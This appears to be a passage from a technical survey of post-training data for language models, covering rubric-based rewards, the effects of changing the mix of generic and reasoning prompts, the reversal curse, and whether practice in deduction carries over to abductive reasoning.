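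The models are a further limitation, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both date from 2024 and the closest replication used a model of the same size. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tuning and reinforcement-learning data from the RLMT experiments, using different reward models. With an ordinary reward model, reasoning raised AlpacaEval 2 from 30.1% to 33.2% and WildBench from 47.2 to 49.8, but the gaps were about the same before reinforcement learning. With a reward model that reasons, compares each response with several reference answers and counts its wins, the best version scored 41.3% with reasoning and 34.8% without. So the benefit reappears, but with an ordinary reward model it is much smaller than the largest gains Bhaskar and colleagues report.

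### Rubrics and multiple choice

Since a general reward model may overlook weak reasoning in a fluent answer, several teams have tried to make the reward more specific. One way is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write weighted criteria before training began. A judge model then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which gives a value $v_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0. With weights $w_i$, the rubric score is

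$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose that a rubric for the footbridge question has three criteria: inferring from the rust that two rods broke earlier (weight 3), ruling out the crowd and the wind as the immediate cause (weight 2), and suggesting an inspection (weight 1). A list of common causes that ends by recommending an inspection scores 1/6, or 0.17. A diagnosis that includes the inference, suggests an inspection and gets half credit for ruling out only the wind scores 5/6, or 0.83. If a judge of overall quality gave both answers 0.8, averaging the rubric and judge scores would still give the list 0.48 and the diagnosis 0.82.

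GPT-5 writes the rubric from the prompt alone. If it misses what a clue such as the rust implies, the trained model gets no reward for making that inference.

Weng and colleagues combine the rubric with a score for overall quality. When a prompt sets checkable conditions, they also use a program to test whether the response meets them. They trained four models on 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. The average over five tests rose from 60.7 to 65.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 63.9 to 71.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash, both much larger than the RLMT models. IFEval scores also rose, unlike in the RLMT experiments, and the condition-checking program is a likely reason. Rewards for open-ended work can therefore improve larger and newer models, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it compares each model before and after training.

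A checklist can also be used to score the reasoning trace. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) compares preferred and rejected responses to find the considerations that made the preferred ones better, then rewards traces that cover them. Because good traces tend to precede good responses, rewarding both would partly reward the same quality twice. The method therefore subtracts the part of the checklist score that the response's own reward already predicts.

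Another approach turns open-ended requests into problems that a program can check. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed a model a request with two existing responses, one of which a judge had preferred. The model reasoned about which was better and answered A or B, and a program compared its answer with the judge's preference.

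Training on these questions alone made the models' responses very short, so Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. With both kinds of training, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 over seven tests, compared with 37.5 for reward-model training alone. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.3 points over the same baseline, and a model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.5. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 33.8 after direct preference optimization on the same pairs of responses, which suggests that reasoning about the choice mattered more than the extra preference data.

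The program can only check agreement with a recorded preference, so any bias toward style in those preferences remains. Multiple choice also gives the model the possible answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the answer options from a set of university-level mathematics and engineering questions. Scores fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. In one case, Qwen3-235B worked backward from the options when it had them and made false assumptions when it didn't. A model trained to choose between two diagnoses of the footbridge would still have to come up with the diagnoses itself when a user asks what happened.

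## What happens when the mix of prompts is changed

If tuning only brings out what pretraining taught, changing the mix should make little difference once a dataset has a few thousand decent examples. Scores should rise and fall with the data if models instead use the skills that their tuning examples require. Researchers have tested these predictions by adding, removing and swapping whole categories of prompts. In most of their experiments, a model gets worse at mathematics when it trains on fewer worked problems, but barely worse when it keeps all the problems and also trains on a large amount of conversation. Generic prompts therefore seem to do harm mainly when they replace other examples. But nearly all the reasoning tests use prompts that look like exercises, so they can't show whether a model would reason about the fallen footbridge.

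### Amount and share

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic experiment in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets and paired each dataset with a test. They paired solutions to school mathematics problems with GSM8K, and the programming examples in Code Alpaca with HumanEval, a coding test. They paired ShareGPT, which contains about 86,000 conversations between users and chatbots, with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers out of ten.

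In the first experiments, each model was trained on one dataset at a time, at five sizes from 1/256 of the data to all of it. Mathematics scores kept rising with more data. Chat ratings rose sharply up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that, which agrees with LIMA. Coding scores rose steadily in the largest model but erratically in the two smaller ones.

Dong and colleagues then combined the datasets. The combination helped when each dataset was tiny and did some harm at full size. These are the full-size results for the smallest model:

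| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.1% | 10.4% | 5.88 |
| Mathematics only | 49.1% | 6.7% | 2.53 |
| Code only | 4.5% | 18.4% | 4.30 |
| All three together | 47.5% | 14.6% | 5.76 |
| Mathematics and code first, then conversations | 32.6% | 15.2% | 6.02 |
| The same, with a little mathematics and code in the second stage | 41.9% | 17.7% | 6.08 |

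The model trained only on conversations solved 11.1% of the word problems, while the model trained on the same conversations together with the mathematics and code solved 47.5%, nearly as many as the mathematics specialist. The first model's low score therefore came mostly from a lack of practice with problems rather than from conversations suppressing its mathematical ability.

In another set of runs, Dong and colleagues kept all the mathematics and code and varied the conversations from 1/256 of ShareGPT to the whole of it. GSM8K scores hardly changed. Nor did MT-Bench scores when they kept the conversations and varied the mathematics and code. They conclude that the amount of data for an ability matters more than its ratio to other data. Coding was an exception. HumanEval scores fluctuated with the ratio, which they attribute to the code in ShareGPT, whose format differs from that of Code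 Alpaca. Combining the datasets did less harm when they removed the conversations about code and mathematics, leaving 63,000 conversations.

The conclusion about ratios needs some care, because the share of generic prompts can't change on its own. If a dataset has $G$ generic examples and $S$ reasoning examples, the generic share is

$$g = \frac{G}{G+S}$$

An experimenter can raise $g$ by adding generic examples, which enlarges the dataset, or by replacing reasoning examples with generic ones, which reduces practice at reasoning. Dong and colleagues added conversations and found little harm to mathematics. Their mathematics scores rose with every increase in data, however, which suggests that making a dataset of fixed size 90% conversation would lower them.

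The order of training had a much larger effect than the ratio. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code first and conversations afterwards, its GSM8K score dropped from 47.5% to 32.6%. The only mathematics in the last stage was whatever the conversations happened to include, and the model lost some of the ability it had gained.

Dong and colleagues' remedy, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, keeps the two stages but adds a small sample of the mathematics and code data to the conversations. Adding 1/256 of that data raised GSM8K accuracy from 32.6% to 41.9% in the smallest model and from 44.2% to 56.4% in the largest, without lowering the chat ratings. Larger samples preserved mathematical ability better but began to reduce general ability. The large gain from such a small sample suggests that including a skill in the data at all can matter more than its exact share.

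### Adding conversations to a reasoning mix

Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, asked a similar question about models that write reasoning traces. They tuned a checkpoint of their previous model, OLMo 2, on 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of mathematics, code and science problems. They then repeated the tuning with up to 100,000 further examples from one category at a time.

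| Training data | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP (short programs) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Plus WildChat and OpenAssistant | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 25.8 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Plus safety prompts | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 22.0 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Plus precise instruction following | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
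| Plus SYNTHETIC-2 (problems with verified solutions) | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 26.9 | 53.4 |

OpenAssistant, like WildChat, is a collection of conversations, so the second row comes closest to a test of generic prompts. Adding conversations doubled the AlpacaEval score, raised IFEval by 13 points and left mathematics almost unchanged. It lowered the HumanEval score, but this loss does not seem specific to generic prompts, because safety prompts also lowered that score and prompts for precise instruction following lowered it more. Conversations raised the score on MBPP, the other coding benchmark.

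Each addition also enlarged the dataset, to as much as twice its original size, so a gain could come from more training of any kind. The safety row is a rough check on this, because the safety and conversation additions were probably of similar size (each type supplies about 90,000 examples in the final Olmo 3 mix). Safety prompts raised AlpacaEval by 14 points, and conversations raised it by 19.5. Most of the gain in chat may therefore come from adding any data outside mathematics, code and science. The IFEval gain depended more on the type of data, with 5 points from safety prompts and 13 from conversations.

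The logic-puzzle score also rose, from 21.0 to 25.8, when the team added conversations. If generic prompts made models shallow, the score would be expected to fall. But DeepSeek R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each of these prompts, so the experiment can't show how training on a hundred thousand encyclopedia-style answers would have affected the model.

Two other runs replaced part of the base mix instead of adding to it. When the team replaced its code examples with a set from NVIDIA, HumanEval fell from 35.4 to 22.6 and IFEval from 35.7 to 26.6, while MATH stayed at 74.4. Changing only the source of the code examples thus lowered IFEval by 9 points, compared with the 13-point gain from adding conversations. A table of category shares therefore omits much of what determines a model's scores.

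Experiments with long traces are expensive, so in the preference stage the team saved money by first comparing prompt mixes using direct answers, then generating reasoning versions of the three best. This is sensible, but it assumes that a mix that works well for direct answers will also work well for reasoning.

### Filtering out generic prompts

Djuhera and colleagues also tested how their quality filter affected the tuned models. The filter kept a total of about 80,000 examples from samples of about 100,000 each from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. It removed many information-seeking prompts and also shrank the advice seeking, creative writing and general reasoning categories. The relaxed version of the filter restored about 3,000 examples.

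| Model and test | Tülu 3 sample | SmolTalk sample | Quality only (80,000) | Quality and task type (83,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 66.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 50.6 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 65.9 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 69.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, IFEval | 49.1 | 47.9 | 49.2 | 52.5 |

Selecting training data by quality alone made Llama worse at following instructions and coding. Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed prompts that taught the model to follow instructions. Restoring some of them repaired coding, but Llama's instruction-following score fell by another half point. Only the much smaller SmolLM2 improved on IFEval, by 3.3 points.

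These differences are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the recovery from 48.8% to 51.2% means four more problems solved. When the team applied the second recipe to the full datasets, training on the resulting mix of 808,000 examples gave a score of 74.8 on IFEval, compared with 74.1 for Tülu 3 and 74.5 for SmolTalk. That is a good result for a smaller dataset but weak evidence about any one type of prompt.

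The original Tülu 3 dataset has a much larger share of mathematics than the original SmolTalk, which has three times the share of editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice. After full training, Llama scored about the same on GSM8K (74.4 with Tülu 3 and 74.8 with SmolTalk). On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of varied and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, it scored 39.1 with Tülu 3 and 45.5 with SmolTalk, compared with 46.5 before tuning. So the mix with more mathematics didn't lead to better general reasoning, although the datasets differ in too many ways to say why.

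A larger pruning experiment also affected BBH. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model from a Chinese research institute, whose developers removed about half of their candidate tuning examples for low quality. The mean score over six tests rose from 67.78 to 68.83, and BBH alone rose by 10.1 points. The rise in the mean equals a total gain of only 6.3 points, so the other five scores must have fallen by a net total of nearly 4 points. The developers present the result as evidence that data quality matters more than volume, but it could equally come from a change of mix that favoured one kind of task.

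### Swaps at a fixed size

Keeping the dataset the same size when the mix changes separates the effect of the mix from the effect of more data. In the simplest experiment in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) trained models from scratch to apply rules such as "replace aa with bac" to strings of letters. The dataset always had a million examples, and only the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule the dataset contained, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded.

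With 10,000 rules or more in the training data, models still handled new rules when a few common ones supplied most of the examples. With 1,000 rules, a strong imbalance made accuracy drop sharply because the rarest rules had almost disappeared from the data. For this artificial task at least, a model needs enough different kinds of instruction, and their proportions matter mainly when some kinds become almost absent.

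Zhang and colleagues then tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter code model, on 20,000 examples. It averaged 64.2% on four coding tests when all the examples were about code. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced 2,000 of them, the average rose to 67.1%, higher than the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. When Alpaca replaced 5,000, the average fell to 64.5%. Another code model, CodeQwen, improved from 65.4% to 68.1% with the 2,000-example swap. Some general instructions may help because the model also has to understand the English in a coding request.

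Mistral-7B, a general model, averaged 39.1 on a broad set of tests after tuning on 20,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic. Replacing half of them with Alpaca examples raised the average to 44.8, whereas using 80,000 problems raised it only to 41.7. Instruction following rose from 25.3 to 36.4 with the swap, which accounts for much of the difference. These results suggest that constrained tasks are not always the better use of a training budget.

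In the coding experiments, Alpaca made up at most a quarter of the data, well short of a dataset made up mainly of generic prompts. Kodama and Oda (2026) tested higher shares in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*. They gave four models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters a further 25,000 steps of pretraining on English and Japanese requests with responses. They divided the data into code, mathematics, reasoning and "general", which meant everything else, and varied each category's share of the tokens, with general data making up as much as 100%. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, on about a million examples. The table shows English scores after this tuning.

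| General share | Share of each other category | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 41% | 29% | 3.63 |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 29% | 4.01 |
| 50% | 17% | 27% | 28% | 3.47 |
| 100% | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3.03 |

Models trained only on general data at this stage solved 7% of the word problems, no better than models trained on ordinary text without any requests, which solved 8%. The instruction tuning that followed didn't make up for this, although it included mathematics; 73% of its examples were general.

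The decline in GSM8K scores could simply reflect the falling share of mathematics data, which included GSM8K's own training problems. Other runs in the same study help to separate the effect of less mathematics from that of more general data. In three of them, one category supplied half of the tokens, and mathematics and the other two categories supplied 17% each. The GSM8K score was 27% when the largest category was general, 32% when it was code and 35% when it was reasoning. In the runs without any mathematics, models trained only on code scored 26%, and models trained only on reasoning scored 35%. Code and reasoning data helped the models solve word problems, but general data helped hardly at all.

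This is the strongest evidence here for the view that generic prompts don't give models practice in reasoning, but it has limits. The models are small, the training stage in which the mix varied resembles midtraining more than instruction tuning, and the training loss covered the requests as well as the responses. The general category also contains whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and nothing controlled how its responses were written. Scores on the MT-Bench reasoning questions, which are closer to ordinary requests than GSM8K is, show no steady decline until the general share reaches 100%. On the Japanese versions, the scores were 4.72, 4.16, 4.29 and 3.32 across the same four mixes.

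Kodama and Oda found that raising a category's share of the data from zero to half consistently improved scores in that category, but raising it to 100% usually brought no further gain. Giving reasoning half the data produced better overall chat ratings than an even split in seven of eight comparisons, four of which were statistically significant. Leaving out general data made little difference to those ratings, presumably because the tuning stage supplied so much of it.

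The experiments behind OpenThoughts3 seem at first to contradict the case for variety. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,000 controlled experiments, most of which tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. They ranked 27 sources of coding questions by how well each worked alone, then mixed the best ones in equal parts. The average score over eight tests was 39.9 with the best source, 41.3 with the best two, 38.6 with the best four and 36.4 with the best sixteen. The results for mathematics and science were similar.

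A mix of sixteen ranked sources must include some poor ones, so this experiment varied quality as well as variety. The gap between the best and worst coding sources was 17 points, far larger than most effects of changing category shares. All the sources also came from one subject, and the tests covered only mathematics, code and science. Zhang and colleagues mixed data across subjects and also tested instruction following, where much of the benefit appeared.

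DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses in most of these runs, so the questions changed while the style of response stayed much the same. Training on the best mathematics source raised the original model's average score on two science tests from 29.3 to 45.6, slightly above the result from any of the leading science sources. The coding average fell from 17.3 to 12.4. Practice at long reasoning about mathematics helped greatly with science problems but seems to have hurt programming.

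Varying the answers also helped more than varying the questions. After removing duplicate science questions, Guha and colleagues compared two datasets of the same size, one with a single response per question and one with sixteen responses to each of far fewer questions. The model trained on fewer questions scored 49.7 on science, and the other scored 47.5. This supports repeating prompts, at least for tests that resemble the training problems.

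The final dataset contains 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. Despite all this testing, the team took that ratio from its previous dataset, which had produced a strong model, rather than from an experiment on proportions.

### Long reasoning and instruction following

Too much reasoning data can make a model worse at following instructions. *ZGCM-1* varied the share of long reasoning traces in its tuning mix and reports that adding more helped only up to a point, after which models became wordy and followed instructions less well. The final mix balanced long reasoning, direct answers and strict formatting tasks. The main account of this finding gives no figures for the decline.

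Prompting experiments suggest one way reasoning could cause such a loss. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to think step by step before answering IFEval's prompts. Accuracy fell in 13 of them, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropping from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model did worse on ComplexBench, whose conditions depend on one another.

Li and colleagues read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. It helped models meet some mechanical conditions, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but overlooked a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation to an answer meant to contain only a quotation. Their measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, fit this account. When models had reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words stating the conditions while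 writing the answer.

The losses were much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without extended thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for the related chat model DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons aren't controlled, since R1 also had other training, but they suggest that a habit of reasoning need not make a model much worse at following instructions if it has learned to keep track of them while it reasons.

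The Olmo 3 runs support this more directly. Adding precise instruction-following prompts to the reasoning mix nearly doubled the IFEval score, from 35.7 to 70.4, with almost no change in mathematics scores. The added examples included reasoning traces, so the model still learned to reason, but about conditions such as word limits as well as equations. The developers kept only responses that had been checked to meet the conditions in the prompt.

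Finished models show a similar pattern. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on the 1.2 million mathematics, code and science examples of OpenThoughts3, scores 94.5% on MATH and 51.7% on IFEval in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Olmo 3 Think 7B, tuned on much of the same mathematics plus instruction following, conversation and other data, scores 94.4% on MATH and 77.9% on IFEval before any preference training or reinforcement learning. The broader mix did not visibly reduce performance in mathematics. The two models started from different base models, which could account for some of the gap on IFEval.

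Later training can widen or close the gap. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 83.9% on IFEval after instruction tuning, 80.6% after preference training and 89.0% after reinforcement learning that rewarded obeying conditions. A longer run raised the score to 93.8%, while MATH stayed at about 96% throughout. AlpacaEval fell from 74.2% to 69.1% in that run, so the longer training may have made the model somewhat worse at conversation.

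The trade-off therefore seems to come more from a gap in the training data than from a conflict between two abilities. *ZGCM-1* reports a similar result for agent training. Models tuned only on agent tasks did worse on those tasks than models tuned on both agent and general examples. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction following and step-by-step reasoning in the general data.

### The experiment still needed

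None of these experiments varied only the share of generic prompts. Dong and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team changed the size of the dataset along with the mix. Kodama and Oda fixed the amount of training, but their general examples replaced reasoning examples, and the responses differed in style. Guha and colleagues kept the response style nearly constant but compared only mathematics, code and science questions.

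A cleaner experiment would tune one base model on equal-sized datasets in which generic prompts make up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples and constrained tasks make up the rest. A single teacher model would write every response, with reasoning traces of about the same length for both kinds of prompt, so that changing the mix would not change the amount of written reasoning. The base model should have had no deliberate instruction data in its pretraining, since midtraining on requests and worked answers could hide the effect.

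A second series would use the same prompts but answer the generic ones with plain exposition. If the two series produced similar models, any change would be due to the prompts. If scores fell as the generic share rose, but only in the second series, the cause would be the loss of reasoning from the responses.

The choice of test matters just as much. Each problem should appear once as an exercise and once as an ordinary question. For example, an engineer might ask for the most likely order in which the footbridge's rods broke, while a user might ask what happened. If tuning only selects a format, scores on both versions should stay roughly level across all ten datasets. If models tend to use a skill on prompts like those they learned it from, raising the share of generic prompts with expository answers should lower scores on ordinary questions well before it lowers scores on exercises.

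Testing five shares with two styles of response, three times each, would take 30 training runs of 31,600 examples each. Guha and colleagues ran more than 30 times as many experiments. Writing and grading the ordinary questions would probably take more work than the training.

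## Whether training in one direction of reasoning carries over to others

Gaps in a data mix do little harm if training on one kind of reasoning also improves the others. A developer could then train mostly on mathematics and expect the model to get better at inferring hidden causes (abduction). Training on mathematics problems with long reasoning traces improves scores on many other tests, but most of those tests also have a single right answer. In the most direct test of transfer to abduction so far, extra training on deductive and general reasoning hardly helped.

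### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that training a language model on "A is B" does not teach it the reverse, "B is A". They tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities. One of these, described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), named Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given only the description, the tuned model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

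The failure shrinks when both items are in the prompt. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models could match a name to its description in a multiple-choice question, at least when the training sentences put the name first. So the models had stored the connection but couldn't use it to recall the name.

Training on both orders largely removes the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained this way answered forward and reverse questions about equally well, and attributes the problem to word order rather than a failure to understand that a relation has an inverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, are less encouraging about such remedies because their measurements suggest that the model stores the two directions separately rather than as one fact it can use either way. If so,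 the training data has to cover each direction.

To find the cause of a footbridge collapse, the model also has to recall that a rusted fracture indicates an old break. But pretraining text probably contains common facts like this in both orders, and the rest of the task is inference.

### Forward and backward questions in one small world

Zhu and colleagues tested inference in their artificial world of people, objects and family ties. Each object has an owner, a holder and a condition, either intact or broken. Gifts, sales and exchanges change both the owner and the holder, loans and returns change only the holder, and breaking or repairing an object changes only its condition. Because a program tracks the state of every object after every event, it can check each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer.

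One example follows an ivory chess piece through ten events. Karen sells it to Charity, who lends it to Dustin and gets it back. Charity breaks it, then exchanges it for Esther's ebony cane. Esther repairs the chess piece, breaks it again and gives it to Karen, who repairs it and sells it to Eric. The story mixes these events with others about the cane and with statements about who is related to whom.

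The forward question is who has the chess piece at the end. The model can go through the story in order, update the state after each event, and arrive at the answer, Eric.

The backward question leaves the exchange out of the story, and the model has to infer it. The expected solution works backward from the end. Eric bought an intact piece from Karen, who had just repaired it, so those two events fit together. The earlier events also fit until the solution reaches Esther's repair. Esther must have owned a broken piece before repairing it, but the previous event leaves the broken piece with Charity, so it must have passed from Charity to Esther in between. A gift or a sale could account for that, but an exchange also explains why Charity later repairs a cane that used to be Esther's.

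The stories vary in difficulty by depth and complexity. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, from one to ten. Complexity has six levels and measures how much else happens in the story. The simplest stories follow one object among five to eight people, and the most complex follow five objects among 18 to 25 people, with frequent exchanges. The test has 80 stories for each of the 60 combinations of depth and complexity.

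Zhu and colleagues pretrained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on 3.2 million stories, so they knew exactly what it had seen. These stories had depths of one to four and only the two lowest levels of complexity. The team then gave the model reinforcement learning on 220,000 tasks: 140,000 deductive, 60,000 abductive, 10,000 inductive and 10,000 analogical. They did this 15 times from the same starting point, each time with a recipe that drew its tasks from a different part of the grid. The reward for a response was

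$$R = A\,(0.8P + 0.2)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $P$ is 1 if the whole reasoning trace matches the expected one. Otherwise each is 0. A correct answer with a faulty trace therefore earned 0.2, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

Recipes that varied both the depth and the complexity of the stories did best overall. One that combined deep but simple stories with shallow but complex ones scored 5.5 points higher on first attempts than a recipe that varied only complexity, and 7.2 points higher than one that varied only depth. On abductive questions, however, these three recipes did about equally well. Mixing all levels of difficulty from the start worked better than moving from easy stories to hard ones in three stages.

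### Results outside the trained region

Zhu and colleagues measured how well training transferred by comparing results on the combinations of depth and complexity that a recipe included with results on those it left out. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. For deductive, inductive and analogical questions, the gains on the combinations left out were about 50–70% of the gains on those included. For abductive questions, performance on the combinations left out fell below that of the starting model.

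Most of the declines were small. The team tested ten recipes separately, and six showed a statistically significant loss. Five of these losses were between 0.7 and 4.8 points, and the sixth was 17.9. The other four showed almost no change.

The largest loss, 17.9 points, looks like forgetting. That recipe included every combination except those the model had practised in pretraining, so the loss was on the easiest stories. The five largest losses all came from recipes that left out the pretraining region. Keeping some easy problems in the mix might prevent much of the damage, just as a small sample of mathematics protected the models of Dong and colleagues. But it didn't make abductive practice carry over any more to other combinations, where scores changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 points for the four recipes that included at least part of the pretraining region.

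This comparison concerns transfer between levels of difficulty. Every recipe contained all four kinds of task in the same proportions, so the comparison can't show whether practice in one direction of reasoning, such as deduction, helps with another, such as abduction.

There is some sign of a link between deductive and abductive reasoning. Recipes that produced larger deductive gains at a given depth and complexity also tended to produce larger abductive gains, with a correlation of 0.40. Inductive and analogical gains also rose and fell together. Zhu and colleagues point out that backward questions contain forward steps, because the model has to work out what state one event leaves the object in to check whether that event fits the next.

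In an appendix, they vary the split between deductive and abductive tasks while keeping the total at about 220,000. They compare the original split of 140,000 deductive and 60,000 abductive tasks with an even split of 100,000 each, and with 60,000 deductive and 140,000 abductive. A larger abductive share improved abductive performance but could lower other scores. The original split did best overall, but about two thirds of the test questions are deductive, so a mix heavy in deduction has an advantage in any overall score that counts them equally. Training on deductive or abductive tasks alone gave less stable results than mixing them, which suggests that neither kind of training can fully replace the other and that the two can share a dataset.

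When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, as ordinary RLVR does, abductive performance fell below the starting model's in both recipes they tried. Giving the trace a fifth of the weight in the reward was enough to prevent this. But their test counts a response as correct only if its trace also matches, so a model rewarded only for answers may have lost points for sound reasoning in a different form.

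### Whether backward questions are simply harder

Existing models showed the same gap between deduction and abduction when Zhu and colleagues gave them the same test, with three solved examples in each prompt.

| Model | Deductive | Abductive | Inductive | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.827 | 0.265 | 0.743 | 0.617 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.262 | 0.746 | 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.615 | 0.135 | 0.614 | 0.522 |
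| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.219 | 0.032 | 0.201 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.106 | 0.013 | 0.522 | 0.316 |
| The 107-million-parameter model, best-known recipe | 0.559 | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.823 |

The last row shows the results of training on both deep, simple stories and shallow, complex ones. Direct practice brought this tiny model close to GPT-5.4 on abductive questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that existing models do poorly because their post-training emphasizes reverse inference less.

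The scores may not accurately reflect what these models can do. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored about half as much on deductive questions as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model. A likely explanation is that it often reasoned in a form that the checker rejected. GPT-5.4's abductive score may likewise exclude correct answers with unexpected traces. Some questions may also have more than one good answer. A gift and a sale have identical effects on an object in this world, so a sale could explain the observed states as well as a hidden gift does. The checker accepts equivalent descriptions of the hidden event, but if it counts a sale as a different event, a model that reasoned perfectly still wouldn't get full marks.

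Backward traces are also longer, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. They list the state before and after each event, so they contain at most about twice as many states as forward traces. If each state were equally easy to get right and errors were independent, doubling the number of states would square the accuracy, and GPT-5.4's 0.827 would fall to about 0.68. Reaching 0.265 would take about seven times as many states, so the extra length alone can't explain the gap.

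Increasing model size doesn't close the gap between deduction and abduction either. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with models of 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters, deductive accuracy rose from 46.6% to 65.5% and abductive accuracy from 20.7% to 33.5%. Abduction was the weakest of the four types of reasoning at every scale, and in two other model designs.

The models had more than twice as much deductive practice as abductive practice, which might partly explain this. But they had only a sixth as much inductive or analogical practice as abductive practice, and did far better on both. Those tasks may be easier because they use a small set of kinship rules, 19 for induction and 12 for analogy, all of which appear in training. A model can recall that a father's sister is an aunt without inferring the rule from examples.

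So backward questions in this world are probably harder in themselves, and models have also had less practice with them. The experiment can't show how much each factor matters. It also used only one training run per recipe, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Its stories contain little of the ambiguity or outside knowledge involved in explaining a real collapse.

GPT-5.4's scores vary widely across other tests of abduction. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues had it supply missing facts on two benchmarks of formal reasoning. It scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, where the answers are short and tightly constrained, and 21.5% on ProofWriter, where several missing facts may be plausible. On medical cases, its top three diagnoses included the right one 98.7% of the time when it ranked a supplied list, but 63.0% when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself.

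Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of about 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. In the artificial world, however, GPT-5.4 did nearly three times as well on induction as on abduction. How the three directions rank evidently depends on the tasks researchers choose to represent them.

An experiment with older models shows how deduction can interfere with finding explanations. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, gave models a rule and an observation and asked which hypothesis, if any, explained the observation. GPT-4 scored 42% on these problems and 72% on matching deductive ones. It failed every problem where neither hypothesis explained the observation. In each of these, one hypothesis followed logically from the rule and the observation,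 so GPT-4 was probably choosing a valid deduction when the question asked for an explanation. Eight worked examples raised Llama-3-70B's score from 37% to 75% but lowered GPT-4's to 29%.

Anyone who claims that AI is weak at working backward from a goal would also have to explain how it solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

### From mathematics to other problems

Mathematics makes up so much of recent training mixes that its effect on other kinds of reasoning matters more than any other kind of transfer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that this effect depends on how the mathematical solutions are written.

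Training on mathematics examples with short solutions mostly improved performance on mathematics. The team tuned Mistral-7B on general conversations, either alone or mixed with an equal number of mathematics examples. Adding the mathematics examples raised the model's GSM8K score from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning tests by one to three points each. A second mathematics dataset, with solutions that included code, also lowered scores on six of the eight tests.

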